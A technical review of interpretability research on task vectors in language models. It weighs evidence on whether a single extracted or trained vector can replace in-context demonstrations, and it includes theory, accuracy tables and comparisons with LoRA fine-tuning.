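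Showing that one vector isn't enough for a task is much harder than showing that one is, because failing to find a vector doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers have tried to do this using a theory of what a task vector can represent, and by testing tasks more demanding than naming capitals or forming plurals.

### A vector that acts like one demonstration

Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector behaves like a single demonstration made by mixing the real ones. They first called this the linear combination conjecture, and they speak of "representative demonstrations" in the version published at ICLR 2026.

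They derive it for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix $W$, and each demonstration consists of an input vector $x_i$ and an output vector $y_i = W x_i$. The model has to predict the output for a new input $x$. The best one-layer model estimates the matrix from the demonstrations and applies the estimate to the query. Up to a constant factor, and in its simplest form, this is

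$$\hat W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = \hat W x$$

which is the one-step gradient descent of the earlier theories.

Now put an empty arrow token between each input and its output. Dong and colleagues show that the first layer can write a weighted mixture of all the demonstrations into an arrow's state, using the same weights $\beta_i$ for the inputs and the outputs:

$$x_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

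If this state goes into a prompt that contains only a query, the later layers receive what looks like one demonstration, $x_{\mathrm{tv}} \to y_{\mathrm{tv}}$. Their estimate is then $\hat W = y_{\mathrm{tv}}\, x_{\mathrm{tv}}^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so its output is a multiple of $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$ for every query.

The theorem shows only that training can settle at a solution of this form. But the small models Dong and colleagues trained did learn weights with the predicted structure, and inserting the arrow's state worked about as well as giving the model one demonstration.

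The vector is surprisingly little help to the simplified model, which did no better when trained with arrows than without them. The mixtures lowered the training loss only when training also deleted tokens at random, because they then served as a backup copy of the demonstrations. Language model training doesn't always include random deletions, but Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalization disturb the hidden states enough to have a similar effect.

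#### Changing the case of a letter

The theory predicts trouble with tasks that run in both directions. Suppose the task is to change a letter's case, whichever case it has. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), and let the demonstrations be a → A and A → a. With both of them available, the estimate is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

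which swaps the two letters, as it should. If we instead merge the demonstrations with a weight of ½ each, $x_{\mathrm{tv}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$ are both (½, ½), and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

Given "a", this returns (¼, ¼), a tie between the two letters. Putting all the weight on a → A gives the right answer for "a" but returns (0, 0) for "A". No pair of positive weights gets both letters right. (A negative weight on one demonstration would, because it makes the two letters act as opposites.)

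In general, if a rank-one matrix $W$ takes $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix are multiples of one vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B by mixing tasks with their inverses. The vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations.

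| Task | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, vector | Reverse, demonstrations | Reverse, vector | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
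| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Letter case is the clearest example. The model does the mixed task perfectly from demonstrations. With the vector, it finds the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time. The other rows are harder to interpret because the model also does much worse from demonstrations once the two directions are mixed. With past tenses, its accuracy from demonstrations drops from 0.98 to 0.52.

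Two tasks did not have this problem. Copying a letter scored 0.98 with the vector and 1.00 with demonstrations, and antonyms scored 0.73 with the vector and 0.83 with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues treat copying as the case $y = x$ and antonyms as the case $y = -x$.

#### How literally to take the theory

Taken literally, the theory rules out tasks that the vector can carry. If every output is a multiple of one vector, there can be at most two different top answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Uppercasing the alphabet needs 26 different answers, and the vector got 91% of them right. The exception for $y = x$ doesn't really explain the result for copying letters, because copying also needs 26 answers and the proof covers only a single pair. A pretrained model must do more with the vector than multiply by it.

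A looser version of the claim is more plausible. The pair "a → A" fits both "make it uppercase" and "change the case", and a model that has seen a lot of uppercasing will probably default to uppercasing. The pair "happy → sad" doesn't have this ambiguity, because "give the opposite" works in both directions. On this reading, antonyms are easy because one example is enough to specify the task. This explanation doesn't require the vectors for "happy" and "sad" to be negatives of each other.

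If the vector is worth about one demonstration, it should score about as well as one. Dong and colleagues' results on LLaMA 13B allow the comparison (accuracy in percent):

| Type of task | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 78.8 | 68.8 |
| Algorithmic | 73.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Translation | 57.8 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Linguistic | 56.2 | 76.8 | 85.2 |
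| Mixed directions | 44.8 | 56.5 | 50.7 |

The vector works about as well as one or two demonstrations for four of the five task types, and about as well as three for linguistic tasks. This is fairly consistent with a mixture of ten examples being somewhat clearer than a typical single example.

Other evidence supports the mixing itself. Dong and colleagues changed one demonstration at a time and measured how far the extracted vector moved. Later demonstrations moved it more, as the version of their model with random deletions predicts. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* supports the additive account for function vectors, but found that the weights shifted towards the demonstrations that made the task clear. The linear model can't reproduce this shift because its weights depend only on a demonstration's position.

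If one vector is equivalent to one demonstration, several vectors should be equivalent to several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues tested this by inserting a separate vector at every arrow in prompts with up to four demonstrations. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the mixed-direction tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. They say that the extra vectors consistently helped, but accuracy was slightly lower than with a single vector in six of the 20 combinations of task type and prompt length. The gains on mixed directions were steady but small, and since the prompts still contained real demonstrations, the results don't show how many vectors the task would need without demonstrations.

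### Rules that take several examples to learn

One example isn't enough to specify some rules, even for a human reader. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B strings of one to ten random characters, with the answer 1 for strings of six characters or more and 0 for shorter ones. A demonstration such as "tqb → 0" fits many other rules too.

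LLaMA 7B learned the string task slowly, passing 80% accuracy only with more than seven demonstrations. On country capitals, which Zheng and colleagues call a knowledge task, a single demonstration raised its accuracy from 0 to 70%. A task vector taken from the last arrow worked for capitals but left accuracy on the string task close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They suspected that the information was still at the demonstrations' answers, the 0s and 1s, because the last arrow drew mainly on those tokens. So they recorded the hidden state at each answer and copied all of these states into the matching positions of a prompt whose demonstrations had random answers. Accuracy rose as they patched more positions. They repeated the comparison on other rules with two possible answers:

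| Rule for answering 1 | Demonstrations | Single vector | Single vector, averaged over prompts | Vectors at all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five characters, only "a" and "b" | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| More than five characters, any letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Second number at least the first, 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
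| Second number at least the first, 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In the top row, the vectors at all answers recover 57% of the gap measured from the chance level of 0.5, compared with 39% for the averaged single vector. Zheng and colleagues write that the distributed vectors did best on every task, but the averaged single vector scored slightly higher on digits. The model is barely better than chance on the fourth rule, so that row is weak evidence about any vector.

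The two kinds of task also differ across layers. For capitals, patching the answers worked best in earlier layers and patching the last arrow worked best in later ones, as if the model collected the separate pieces into one state. Zheng and colleagues saw no such shift on the string task.

They call the states at the answers "rule vectors" and argue that these hold an abstract rule. Their evidence is that removing the string's length from the states hurt accuracy in the early layers but made little difference around layer 13, where patching works. The states at that depth must hold something coarser than a character count, perhaps just "long, so 1".

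A simpler interpretation is that patching every answer puts the demonstrations back into the prompt in a processed form. The upper layers could then compare the new string with each demonstration, so the model would never need to store a rule in any one place. The results fit this interpretation at least as well. They show where the information is, and they strongly suggest that the last arrow doesn't hold all of it, at least in this one model from 2023.

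### Three thousand everyday tasks

To test task vectors on the kinds of requests people make to chatbots, Tikhonov and colleagues built QuiteAFew, a collection of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. They started from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. A Qwen model discarded instructions that didn't allow 30 different inputs or a checkable answer, and two Qwen models wrote the new pairs. The tasks most often begin with "given" (294 tasks), "generate" (193), "rewrite" (178), "create" (159) and "classify" (125).

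Each test used seven demonstrations and one query. The grader's average correctness score with the vector was below 3 out of 10 at every layer of Llama-3-8B across 1,000 tasks. The vectors did well on some tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, rewriting a sentence as a command, or sorting a topic into technology, business, travel or sports.

On other tasks, the model did no better with the vector than with the query alone, although it could solve them with demonstrations. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark" to categorize, the model with the vector repeated the three words in various orders, while with demonstrations it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. When the task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the model with the vector repeated the sentence.

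Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that such tasks consist of several subtasks, each with its own vector, and that the model forms each vector just before it needs it. They tested this with car descriptions that the model had to turn into short records of the car's colour, city and model. While the model wrote a record, they replaced the current token's state at layer 15 with the state of a token from another car's record. These are the average probabilities of the correct next token over 100 cars:

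| Next token | No vector | Vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching place in another record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The ordinary task vector changed almost nothing, while the vectors from inside another record helped at every step. The field names are weak evidence because they are the same in every record, so the inserted state may already contain the word "color" as its prediction. The colours, cities and car models are better evidence. The other record usually described a car of a different colour, so the inserted state must have supplied something like "now give the colour".

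This agrees with the Gemma 3 result in which the vector for a second answer formed only at the comma before it. It doesn't quite prove that one vector is too few, though, because the vector at the arrow affects only one token at the start, while each later token gets a state of its own. Adding one vector at every token the model writes, as in Todd and colleagues' experiments with sentences, would be a stronger baseline, but it isn't among the table's three conditions.

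### Negation

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Hitomi Yanaka and Taisei Yamamoto tested vectors on negated sentences from reviews. They used Todd and colleagues' filter to drop queries that the model couldn't answer from demonstrations. The test sentences combined words in ways that no demonstration had, so a vector had to generalize to new sentences.

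One task was to copy out the negating word, which was always "not", "no" or "n't". The harder task was to find the negation's scope, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to. In "They did not repair the radio", the scope is "not repair the radio". The model had to give the scope in one of four formats. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, in percent, next to a simple heuristic that doesn't require understanding the sentence:

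| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, for comparison | 64.5 | 65.1 | |
| Negating word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Scope, copied out | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Scope, in brackets within the sentence | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| A 0 or 1 for each word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Neither model ever got the format with 0s and 1s right, so Yanaka and Yamamoto left it out of the vector experiments. They built function vectors and task vectors for the other formats from ten-shot prompts.

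The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on the negating word, but between 0 and 50% on scope. Because of the filter, lack of ability can't explain the low scores.

The high scores for the negating word need some caution because, with only three possible answers, a vector that just pushed the model towards "not" would do well. The task vectors worked best in late layers, where a hidden state is most likely to contain a finished answer. The function vectors worked best in middle layers, so they are better evidence that something more general carried over.

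Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that scope is difficult either because the answer has several tokens or because the models don't learn the concept from examples. Answer length can't be the only problem, because in GPT-J the vectors also had little effect when the model had to output only the scope's last word. Some of the failure seems to come from how the vectors are extracted, since task vectors did better than function vectors on scope in both models. But neither kind worked well, and the experiment can't show whether a better single vector exists.

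### One subspace for many tasks

Perhaps the last token's state contains the task, but spread over several directions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) develop such a theory for linear regression in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They assume that the tasks in a family differ in only a few respects, so the coefficients for any task are $w = U\beta$, where the matrix $U$ is the same for the whole family and $\beta$ is a short list of $r$ numbers. To infer the task, a learner only has to estimate $\beta$, and the main part of its error depends on $r$ rather than on the size of the hidden state.

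In this theory, each task is still a single point $\beta$ in the shared subspace, so one vector is enough to specify it, even though representing the whole family of tasks takes several directions.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with 34 relations, such as country to capital, and twelve demonstrations per prompt. At layer 30 of 32, they looked for the directions in the last token's state that varied most closely with the targets. Between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions accounted for 98% of that shared variation. They then took two runs on the same query, one with proper demonstrations and one with corrupted ones, and moved only the part of the state that lies in the subspace:

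$$\tilde r = r_{\mathrm{corrupted}} + P\,(r_{\mathrm{clean}} - r_{\mathrm{corrupted}})$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. Accuracy was 40.0% with corrupted demonstrations and 66.0% with proper ones. Patching the whole state gave 65.5%, patching 73 dimensions gave 60.5%, and patching the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy at 40.0%. The small subspace therefore recovered 78.8% of the gap and everything else recovered nothing.

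In another test, they inserted the state for a different relation to see whether the model would switch to it. The model switched 58.8% of the time when they inserted only the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for one from unrelated tasks, and 2.5% with no intervention.

These controls are good, but the experiment probably measures the answer more than the task. Both runs end in the same query, without the dummy query that Hendel and colleagues used, so the clean state at layer 30 may already contain the answer. If the targets used to find the subspace had identified only the relation, 34 relations could have produced at most 34 directions. Tang and colleagues found 68 to 73, so the directions must also reflect differences between answers within a relation. Patching also had almost no effect before layer 15, which is about where ordinary task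 vectors work best in this model.

One of Tang and colleagues' results is closer to the task itself. They subtracted the state of the query alone from its state after 1, 2, 4 or 10 demonstrations, and compared these differences over 50 sets of demonstrations per relation. The differences became more alike as demonstrations were added, with most of the change between one and four, as we would expect if the model were narrowing down $\beta$.

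### The experiment that would settle it

If one vector fails on a task like "answer 1 for six characters or more", the likelier reasons are that the model doesn't collect the task at that token or that the upper layers can't use it from there. Lack of room in the vector is unlikely to explain any of these failures. The rule is short, and a hidden state in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 numbers. The small regression models stored six coefficients in a much smaller state.

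To tell whether a task needs more than one vector or the vector was just poorly extracted, a researcher could train a vector directly instead of taking it from the model's own states. They would pick a task that the model solves from demonstrations, train one inserted vector to maximise accuracy on some queries, and test it on others. If the trained vector works, one vector can carry the task and the extraction was the problem. If it fails, but several vectors trained at different positions succeed, one vector isn't enough.

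Letter case would be a good task for testing whether a trained vector can succeed, because LLaMA 7B can do it from demonstrations but not with the extracted vector, and every query has exactly one right answer. Even if a trained vector succeeded, that wouldn't show that the model ever forms such a vector by itself, since training can find a vector that no prompt produces.

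## Do trained or redesigned vectors recover more?

Several groups have trained vectors directly, though not on the letter-case task. They did so mostly because demonstrations take up room in the prompt, and the model has to process them again for every query unless the server stores the results.

Demonstrations take the most time and memory when they contain images. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) timed the vision-language model Idefics2-8B on questions about pictures. A prompt with only the query was 128 tokens long, and the first token of the answer took 98 milliseconds. With 32 demonstrations, the prompt grew to 3,717 tokens, the first token took almost six seconds, and memory use rose from 16.5 to 68.7 GiB. Text demonstrations add less delay, but Kwon and colleagues still measured 0.22 seconds per query on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 demonstrations, compared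 with 0.02 seconds without them.

Storing the demonstrations saves time but not memory. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit In-Context Learning* that attention needs two stored vectors for every token at every layer. For 1,000 tokens of demonstrations in Llama 2 7B, that comes to 2 × 1,000 × 32 × 4,096, or about 262 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a task vector.

### In-context vectors

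Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors (2023) start from pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence and a polite rewrite. The model reads both texts of each pair, and subtracting one set of hidden states from the other gives one difference per pair. The main direction of these differences is the in-context vector. It has a separate part $v_\ell$ for each layer, and Liu and colleagues add it at every layer and every token:

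$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen. In their 2024 comparison with function vectors, Brumley and colleagues tuned it for each task, along with the number of pairs. They left the function vectors at one strength because changing it produced incoherent text. These are some of their results on Llama 2 7B, in percent (the chat version, except for detoxifying):

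| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Make a toxic sentence harmless | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |
| Turn a negative review positive | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |

The function vector worsened performance on both behavioural tasks, although its detoxification score varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 33 points). The in-context vectors changed the behaviour but damaged the text. On detoxification, a measure of word variety fell from 83 to 47. One steered answer, from Pythia 6.9B, was just "A:" repeated, which contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag. Brumley and colleagues left the most repetitive outputs out of the score, but less damaged text could still have been scored as non-toxic.

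In-context vectors also depended heavily on how the pairs were written. With Liu and colleagues' format, the capitalization vector scored 25.9%, no better than using no vector. It scored 66.5% when the pairs imitated the question-and-answer layout of the test. For the behavioural tasks, the original format gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker effects than those in the table.

Brumley and colleagues suggested that a few attention heads carry precise tasks but not broad behaviours. They found that the top 20 heads had a large total indirect effect on capitals and a small one on detoxification. Later results suggest that the extraction method was at least as responsible for the weak effect on behaviours. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* tests a behavioural task in which the model should favour the short-sighted option in a choice. A single vector trained by gradient descent got higher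 ratings from another language model than function vectors, task vectors and the demonstrations themselves. So one vector at one layer can carry at least some behaviours. Yang and colleagues' success with film reviews, using heads selected in a different way, also supports this.

In-context vectors haven't done well in later tests of precise tasks. On nine classification tasks in Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues got 64.4% with in-context vectors, even after tuning their strength for each task, compared with 66.2% with task vectors and 58.1% with neither. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports nearly random performance from Liu and colleagues' in-context vector method, but the paper mostly concerns small transformers trained on invented tasks, so the result may not apply to large models.

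### Averaging the demonstrations and calibrating the result

Li and colleagues run the model on each demonstration separately. At the last token they record the combined output of the attention heads and the output of the MLP at every layer, and they average these over the demonstrations. Because of the averaging, the order of the demonstrations can't matter. When the model processes a query, they mix the averages $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$ into its own outputs $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$, at every token:

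$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\, \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\, \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell)$$

Setting both $\lambda$s to 0 and both $\beta$s to 1 reproduces the ordinary run. Each layer has four of these numbers, so Llama 2 7B has 128. Li and colleagues fit them by gradient descent on the same demonstrations, which takes a minute or two per task on one graphics card.

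On the nine classification tasks, this method averaged 75.1% and ordinary prompting 76.4%, with five demonstrations per class on all but one task. The zero-shot score was 58.1%, so the method recovered 93% of the gain from demonstrations. But one task, judging whether a sentence is subjective, inflates this figure. Llama 2 scored 52.6% on it with demonstrations and 51.4% without, while the calibrated vectors reached 73.8%. On the other eight tasks, the method averaged about four points below ordinary prompting, compared with about one point across all nine.

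Li and colleagues' method looks worse in later comparisons. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, measured 43.3% for it on 20 more varied tasks in Llama 3 8B, compared with 55.2% for 16 demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues got only 66.4% with it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 63.5% with no vector. But in their main comparison they used default numbers instead of calibrating, because they wanted to compare methods that involve no training. Calibration is a central part of the method, so their figure measures the effect of averaging alone.

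### A different vector for each query

The vectors described so far are the same for every query, but Kang and colleagues generate new ones each time. GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million weights, reads the query, and a linear layer turns its last hidden state into one vector for each layer of a large model. These vectors go into the last token's state. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the linear layer so that the large model, whose weights stay fixed, gives the right answer.

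On Llama 3 8B, this raised average accuracy over the 20 tasks to 62.1%. The gains came mainly from reasoning tasks (76.1%, against 56.0% with 16 demonstrations) and safety tasks. On mathematics it scored 25.8%, below the 29.0% from demonstrations retrieved for their similarity to the query. On five tasks outside its training set, it scored 63.4%, against 56.4% with retrieved demonstrations.

The name "task vector" fits this method loosely. For Llama 3 8B, the linear layer alone needs about 100 million weights (768 × 32 × 4,096), and a vector that depends on the query can contain a guess at the answer as well as the task. Still, the vectors GPT-2 produces don't seem to contain finished answers. A finished answer should work when added near the top of the large model, but adding the vectors only to the top third of the layers gave 32.6%, barely above the 31.1% without them. Adding them only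 to the bottom third gave 60.5%, so the large model evidently does a lot of further processing on them.

#### Matching the distribution instead of the answer

Kwon and colleagues start from how to judge a vector. Two vectors can have the same accuracy while one reproduces the effect of the demonstrations much more closely. Their measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels with the demonstrations $Z$ and with the vector $v$, averaged over queries $x$:

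$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{c} P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x, Z)\, \ln \frac{P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x, Z)}{P_{\mathrm{tv}}(c \mid x, v)}\right]$$

Suppose the demonstrations lead to probabilities of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", and the vector leads to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is "positive" in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but the distance is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. Computing this distance doesn't require correct labels for the test queries. Across repeated draws of demonstrations, smaller distances went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value.

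The measure uses the model's behavior with demonstrations as the ideal, so a vector that corrected the model's mistakes would score worse than one that copied them. It is therefore better for testing whether a vector reproduces in-context learning than whether the vector is useful. It is also based only on the possible labels, so it can't detect when a vector fails to make the model answer with a label.

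To reduce the distance, Kwon and colleagues fit a matrix $W$ that predicts how demonstrations change the last token's final hidden state. They run 256 unlabelled queries with and without the demonstrations and solve for $W$ in one step by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the entries small. The vector for a query is $W h_{\mathrm{zs}}$, where $h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ is the last token's final hidden state in the zero-shot run.

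Only the output matrix $W_U$ comes after that point, so the whole method amounts to a corrected output matrix:

$$W_U (h_{\mathrm{zs}} + W h_{\mathrm{zs}}) = W_U (I + W)\, h_{\mathrm{zs}}$$

No later layer carries out the task, so the method can only read out information that the unaided run already contains. This is a reasonable way to sort news stories but would probably do badly on capitals. Kwon and colleagues tested classification and numerical regression.

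On eight classification tasks it scored 75.5% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, against 82.7% with 30 demonstrations, a recovery of 62%. On Llama 2 13B the recovery was 85%. The 9.2-point improvement over earlier vectors given in the abstract is the Llama 2 13B result; on LLaMA-3.1-8B the improvement was 4.7 points. Fitting the matrix took about 43 seconds and saves 0.2 seconds per query, so it saves time overall after roughly 210 queries.

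Kwon and colleagues also fitted vectors on Qwen-2.5-72B and applied them to the 7-billion-weight version. The small model scored 80.0% with these vectors, up from 73.6% with its own and close to the 80.6% it got from demonstrations. The transfer lowered the score on only one task, sorting questions by type, where the large model did much worse with demonstrations than the small one (75.4% against 87.0%).

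### Training the vector itself

The most direct approach gives up on extraction. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, the researchers add a vector $\theta$ to the last token's state in a zero-shot prompt and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to query $x$. The model's weights don't change. For antonyms, they used 240 pairs for training and 160 to decide when to stop.

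The comparison covered seven tasks on Llama 3.1 8B: capitals, first letters, antonyms, film-review sentiment, question types, and two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 16, the trained vector averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for the task vector, 37.3% for the function vector, and just under 80% for eight demonstrations. The trained vector was also ahead at every other layer. A single vector can therefore carry these tasks, so most of the extracted vectors' shortfall must come from how they are extracted.

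Training more vectors didn't reliably help. Vectors at each of the last five tokens raised accuracy to 86.4%, but using five tokens and every fourth layer together lowered it to 51.4%. The researchers put this down to overfitting on the three simplest tasks. When they trained a vector for prompts that already had eight demonstrations, accuracy rose to 84.6%, so the vector added something that those demonstrations didn't supply. (Confusingly, both this method and Kwon and colleagues' go by the abbreviation LTV, for "learned" and "linear" task vector.)

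#### Two vectors at the input

Ding and colleagues add their vectors to the input embeddings so that every layer can act on them. They add a *readout vector* to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "A:", and a *context vector* to most of the remaining tokens, including those of the question and the image.

The reason for having two is a calculation about the first step of training. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at token $t$. If one vector is shared by all the tokens in a set $S$, and the total size of the change is limited to $\rho$, the largest reduction in loss is approximately

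$$\Gamma(S) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}} \left\lVert \sum_{t \in S} g_t \right\rVert$$

If a prompt has two readout tokens and 198 image tokens with zero gradients, sharing one vector among all 200 gives only $\sqrt{2/200}$, or a tenth, of the loss reduction available from the two readout tokens alone. In Idefics2 on a flower-recognition task, the readout tokens had 76% of the gradient but would have received under 2% of a shared update. Splitting the prompt into text and image tokens instead worked less well.

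Ding and colleagues trained two vectors, using each query twice, once with demonstrations and once without. They tested Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks on five text models (GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three sizes of Pythia), with at most 256 training queries per task. The two vectors averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for fifteen demonstrations, 75.8% for the ordinary task vector, 48.2% for the function vector and 12.5% for the query alone.

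A method by Park and colleagues (2026) reached 91.0% on the same tasks by editing the attention heads in every layer with activations taken from demonstrations. The difference between this result and that of the trained vectors is within noise, so the model's own activations can close almost the whole gap on these simple tasks if the method uses enough of them and learns some of its settings.

### Do they match the demonstrations?

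The table gives accuracy in percent for the redesigned vectors from 2025 and 2026. "Best earlier method" is the most accurate vector or similar intervention from previous work in the same comparison, excluding fine-tuning and prompt tuning.

| Work | Model and tasks | Demonstrations | Best earlier method | New method | Labelled data for the new method | Demonstrations matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
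| Kang and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3 8B, 20 varied tasks | 55.2 (16) | 43.5 | 62.1 | Training sets for the 20 tasks | Beaten, except on mathematics |
| Kang and colleagues (2025) | Mistral 7B, same tasks | 55.5 (16, retrieved) | 44.5 | 58.3 | Same | Beaten, except on mathematics |
| *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B, 7 tasks | Just under 80 (8) | 37.8 | 83.5 | Often hundreds per task | Beaten |
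| Kwon and colleagues (2026) | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8 classification tasks | 82.7 (30) | 70.8 | 75.5 | The 30 demonstrations, plus 256 unlabelled queries | No |
| Kwon and colleagues (2026) | Llama 2 13B, same tasks | 83.0 (30) | 70.2 | 79.5 | Same | No |
| Ding and colleagues (2026) | Five text models, 18 simple tasks | 90.8 (15) | 91.0 | 91.5 | Up to 256 per task, plus 64 for tuning | Matched or slightly beaten |
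| Ding and colleagues (2026) | LLaVA-Interleave-7B, questions about images | 68.6 (8) | 75.4 | 76.1 | 1,000 | Beaten |
| Ding and colleagues (2026) | Idefics2-8B, same task | 67.6 (16) | 71.6 | 73.4 | 1,000 | Beaten |

The methods that beat the demonstrations all had far more labelled data than the prompts did. Kwon and colleagues' method, which used only the labels in the prompt, was the only one that fell short. So the table is poor evidence that a vector conveys the same examples better than a prompt does, but good evidence that a vector can use a few hundred labelled examples where a prompt often can't. In LLaVA, for example, raising the number of demonstrations from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy on the image questions from 68.6% to 62.6%.

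The image results for the trained methods are probably a little too high. Ding and colleagues followed earlier work in scoring these methods on the validation data at their best epoch, an advantage that plain prompting doesn't have. The text results come from separate test queries.

#### Against fine-tuning

If hundreds of labelled examples are available, fine-tuning is the natural alternative. Most of these papers compare against LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small, low-rank change to some of the model's weight matrices.

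On film-review sentiment, the single trained vector scored 92.9% and LoRA 91.6%. To keep the number of trained parameters similar, the researchers limited LoRA to a rank-one change in one layer, far less than people normally use. Kang and colleagues report 56.0% for LoRA and 62.1% for their vectors on the 20 tasks. In Ding and colleagues' text experiments, LoRA averaged 77.7%, below the 86.8% from putting five of the examples in the prompt. A fine-tuned model that does worse than five-shot prompting on plurals and capitals was most likely tuned badly or overfitted. Kwon and colleagues found LoRA worse than their matrix with 10 demonstrations and better with 30 or 50, at about three times the computing time.

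Vectors therefore have the strongest case over fine-tuning when labels are scarce, or when one model has to serve many tasks while storing only a few thousand numbers for each. None of these experiments shows a vector beating carefully tuned LoRA with plenty of data.

### Why a trained vector is weaker evidence about the model

The model produces an extracted vector while reading demonstrations, so if the vector works, the information was there in a form that later layers could use. A trained vector may be unlike anything the model produces.

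The layer or token where a trained vector works best doesn't indicate where the model keeps its own task representation. The clearest case is Ding and colleagues' vectors, which go into the input embeddings. No layer has run at that point, so a colon's embedding is the same with or without demonstrations before it, and the model can't have formed a task representation there. Similarly, a trained vector at the fourth token of the prompt scored 78.4%, while task and function vectors extracted for that position scored below 3%.

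Training can also find shortcuts. Extracted vectors stop working in the late layers, but trained ones still do fairly well there. When decoded into words, trained vectors from these layers give the task's labels, which suggests that they directly make the label words more likely. Consistent with this, a vector trained on one of the sentence-pair datasets scored 46% on the other, which has the same labels, and almost nothing on the remaining five tasks.

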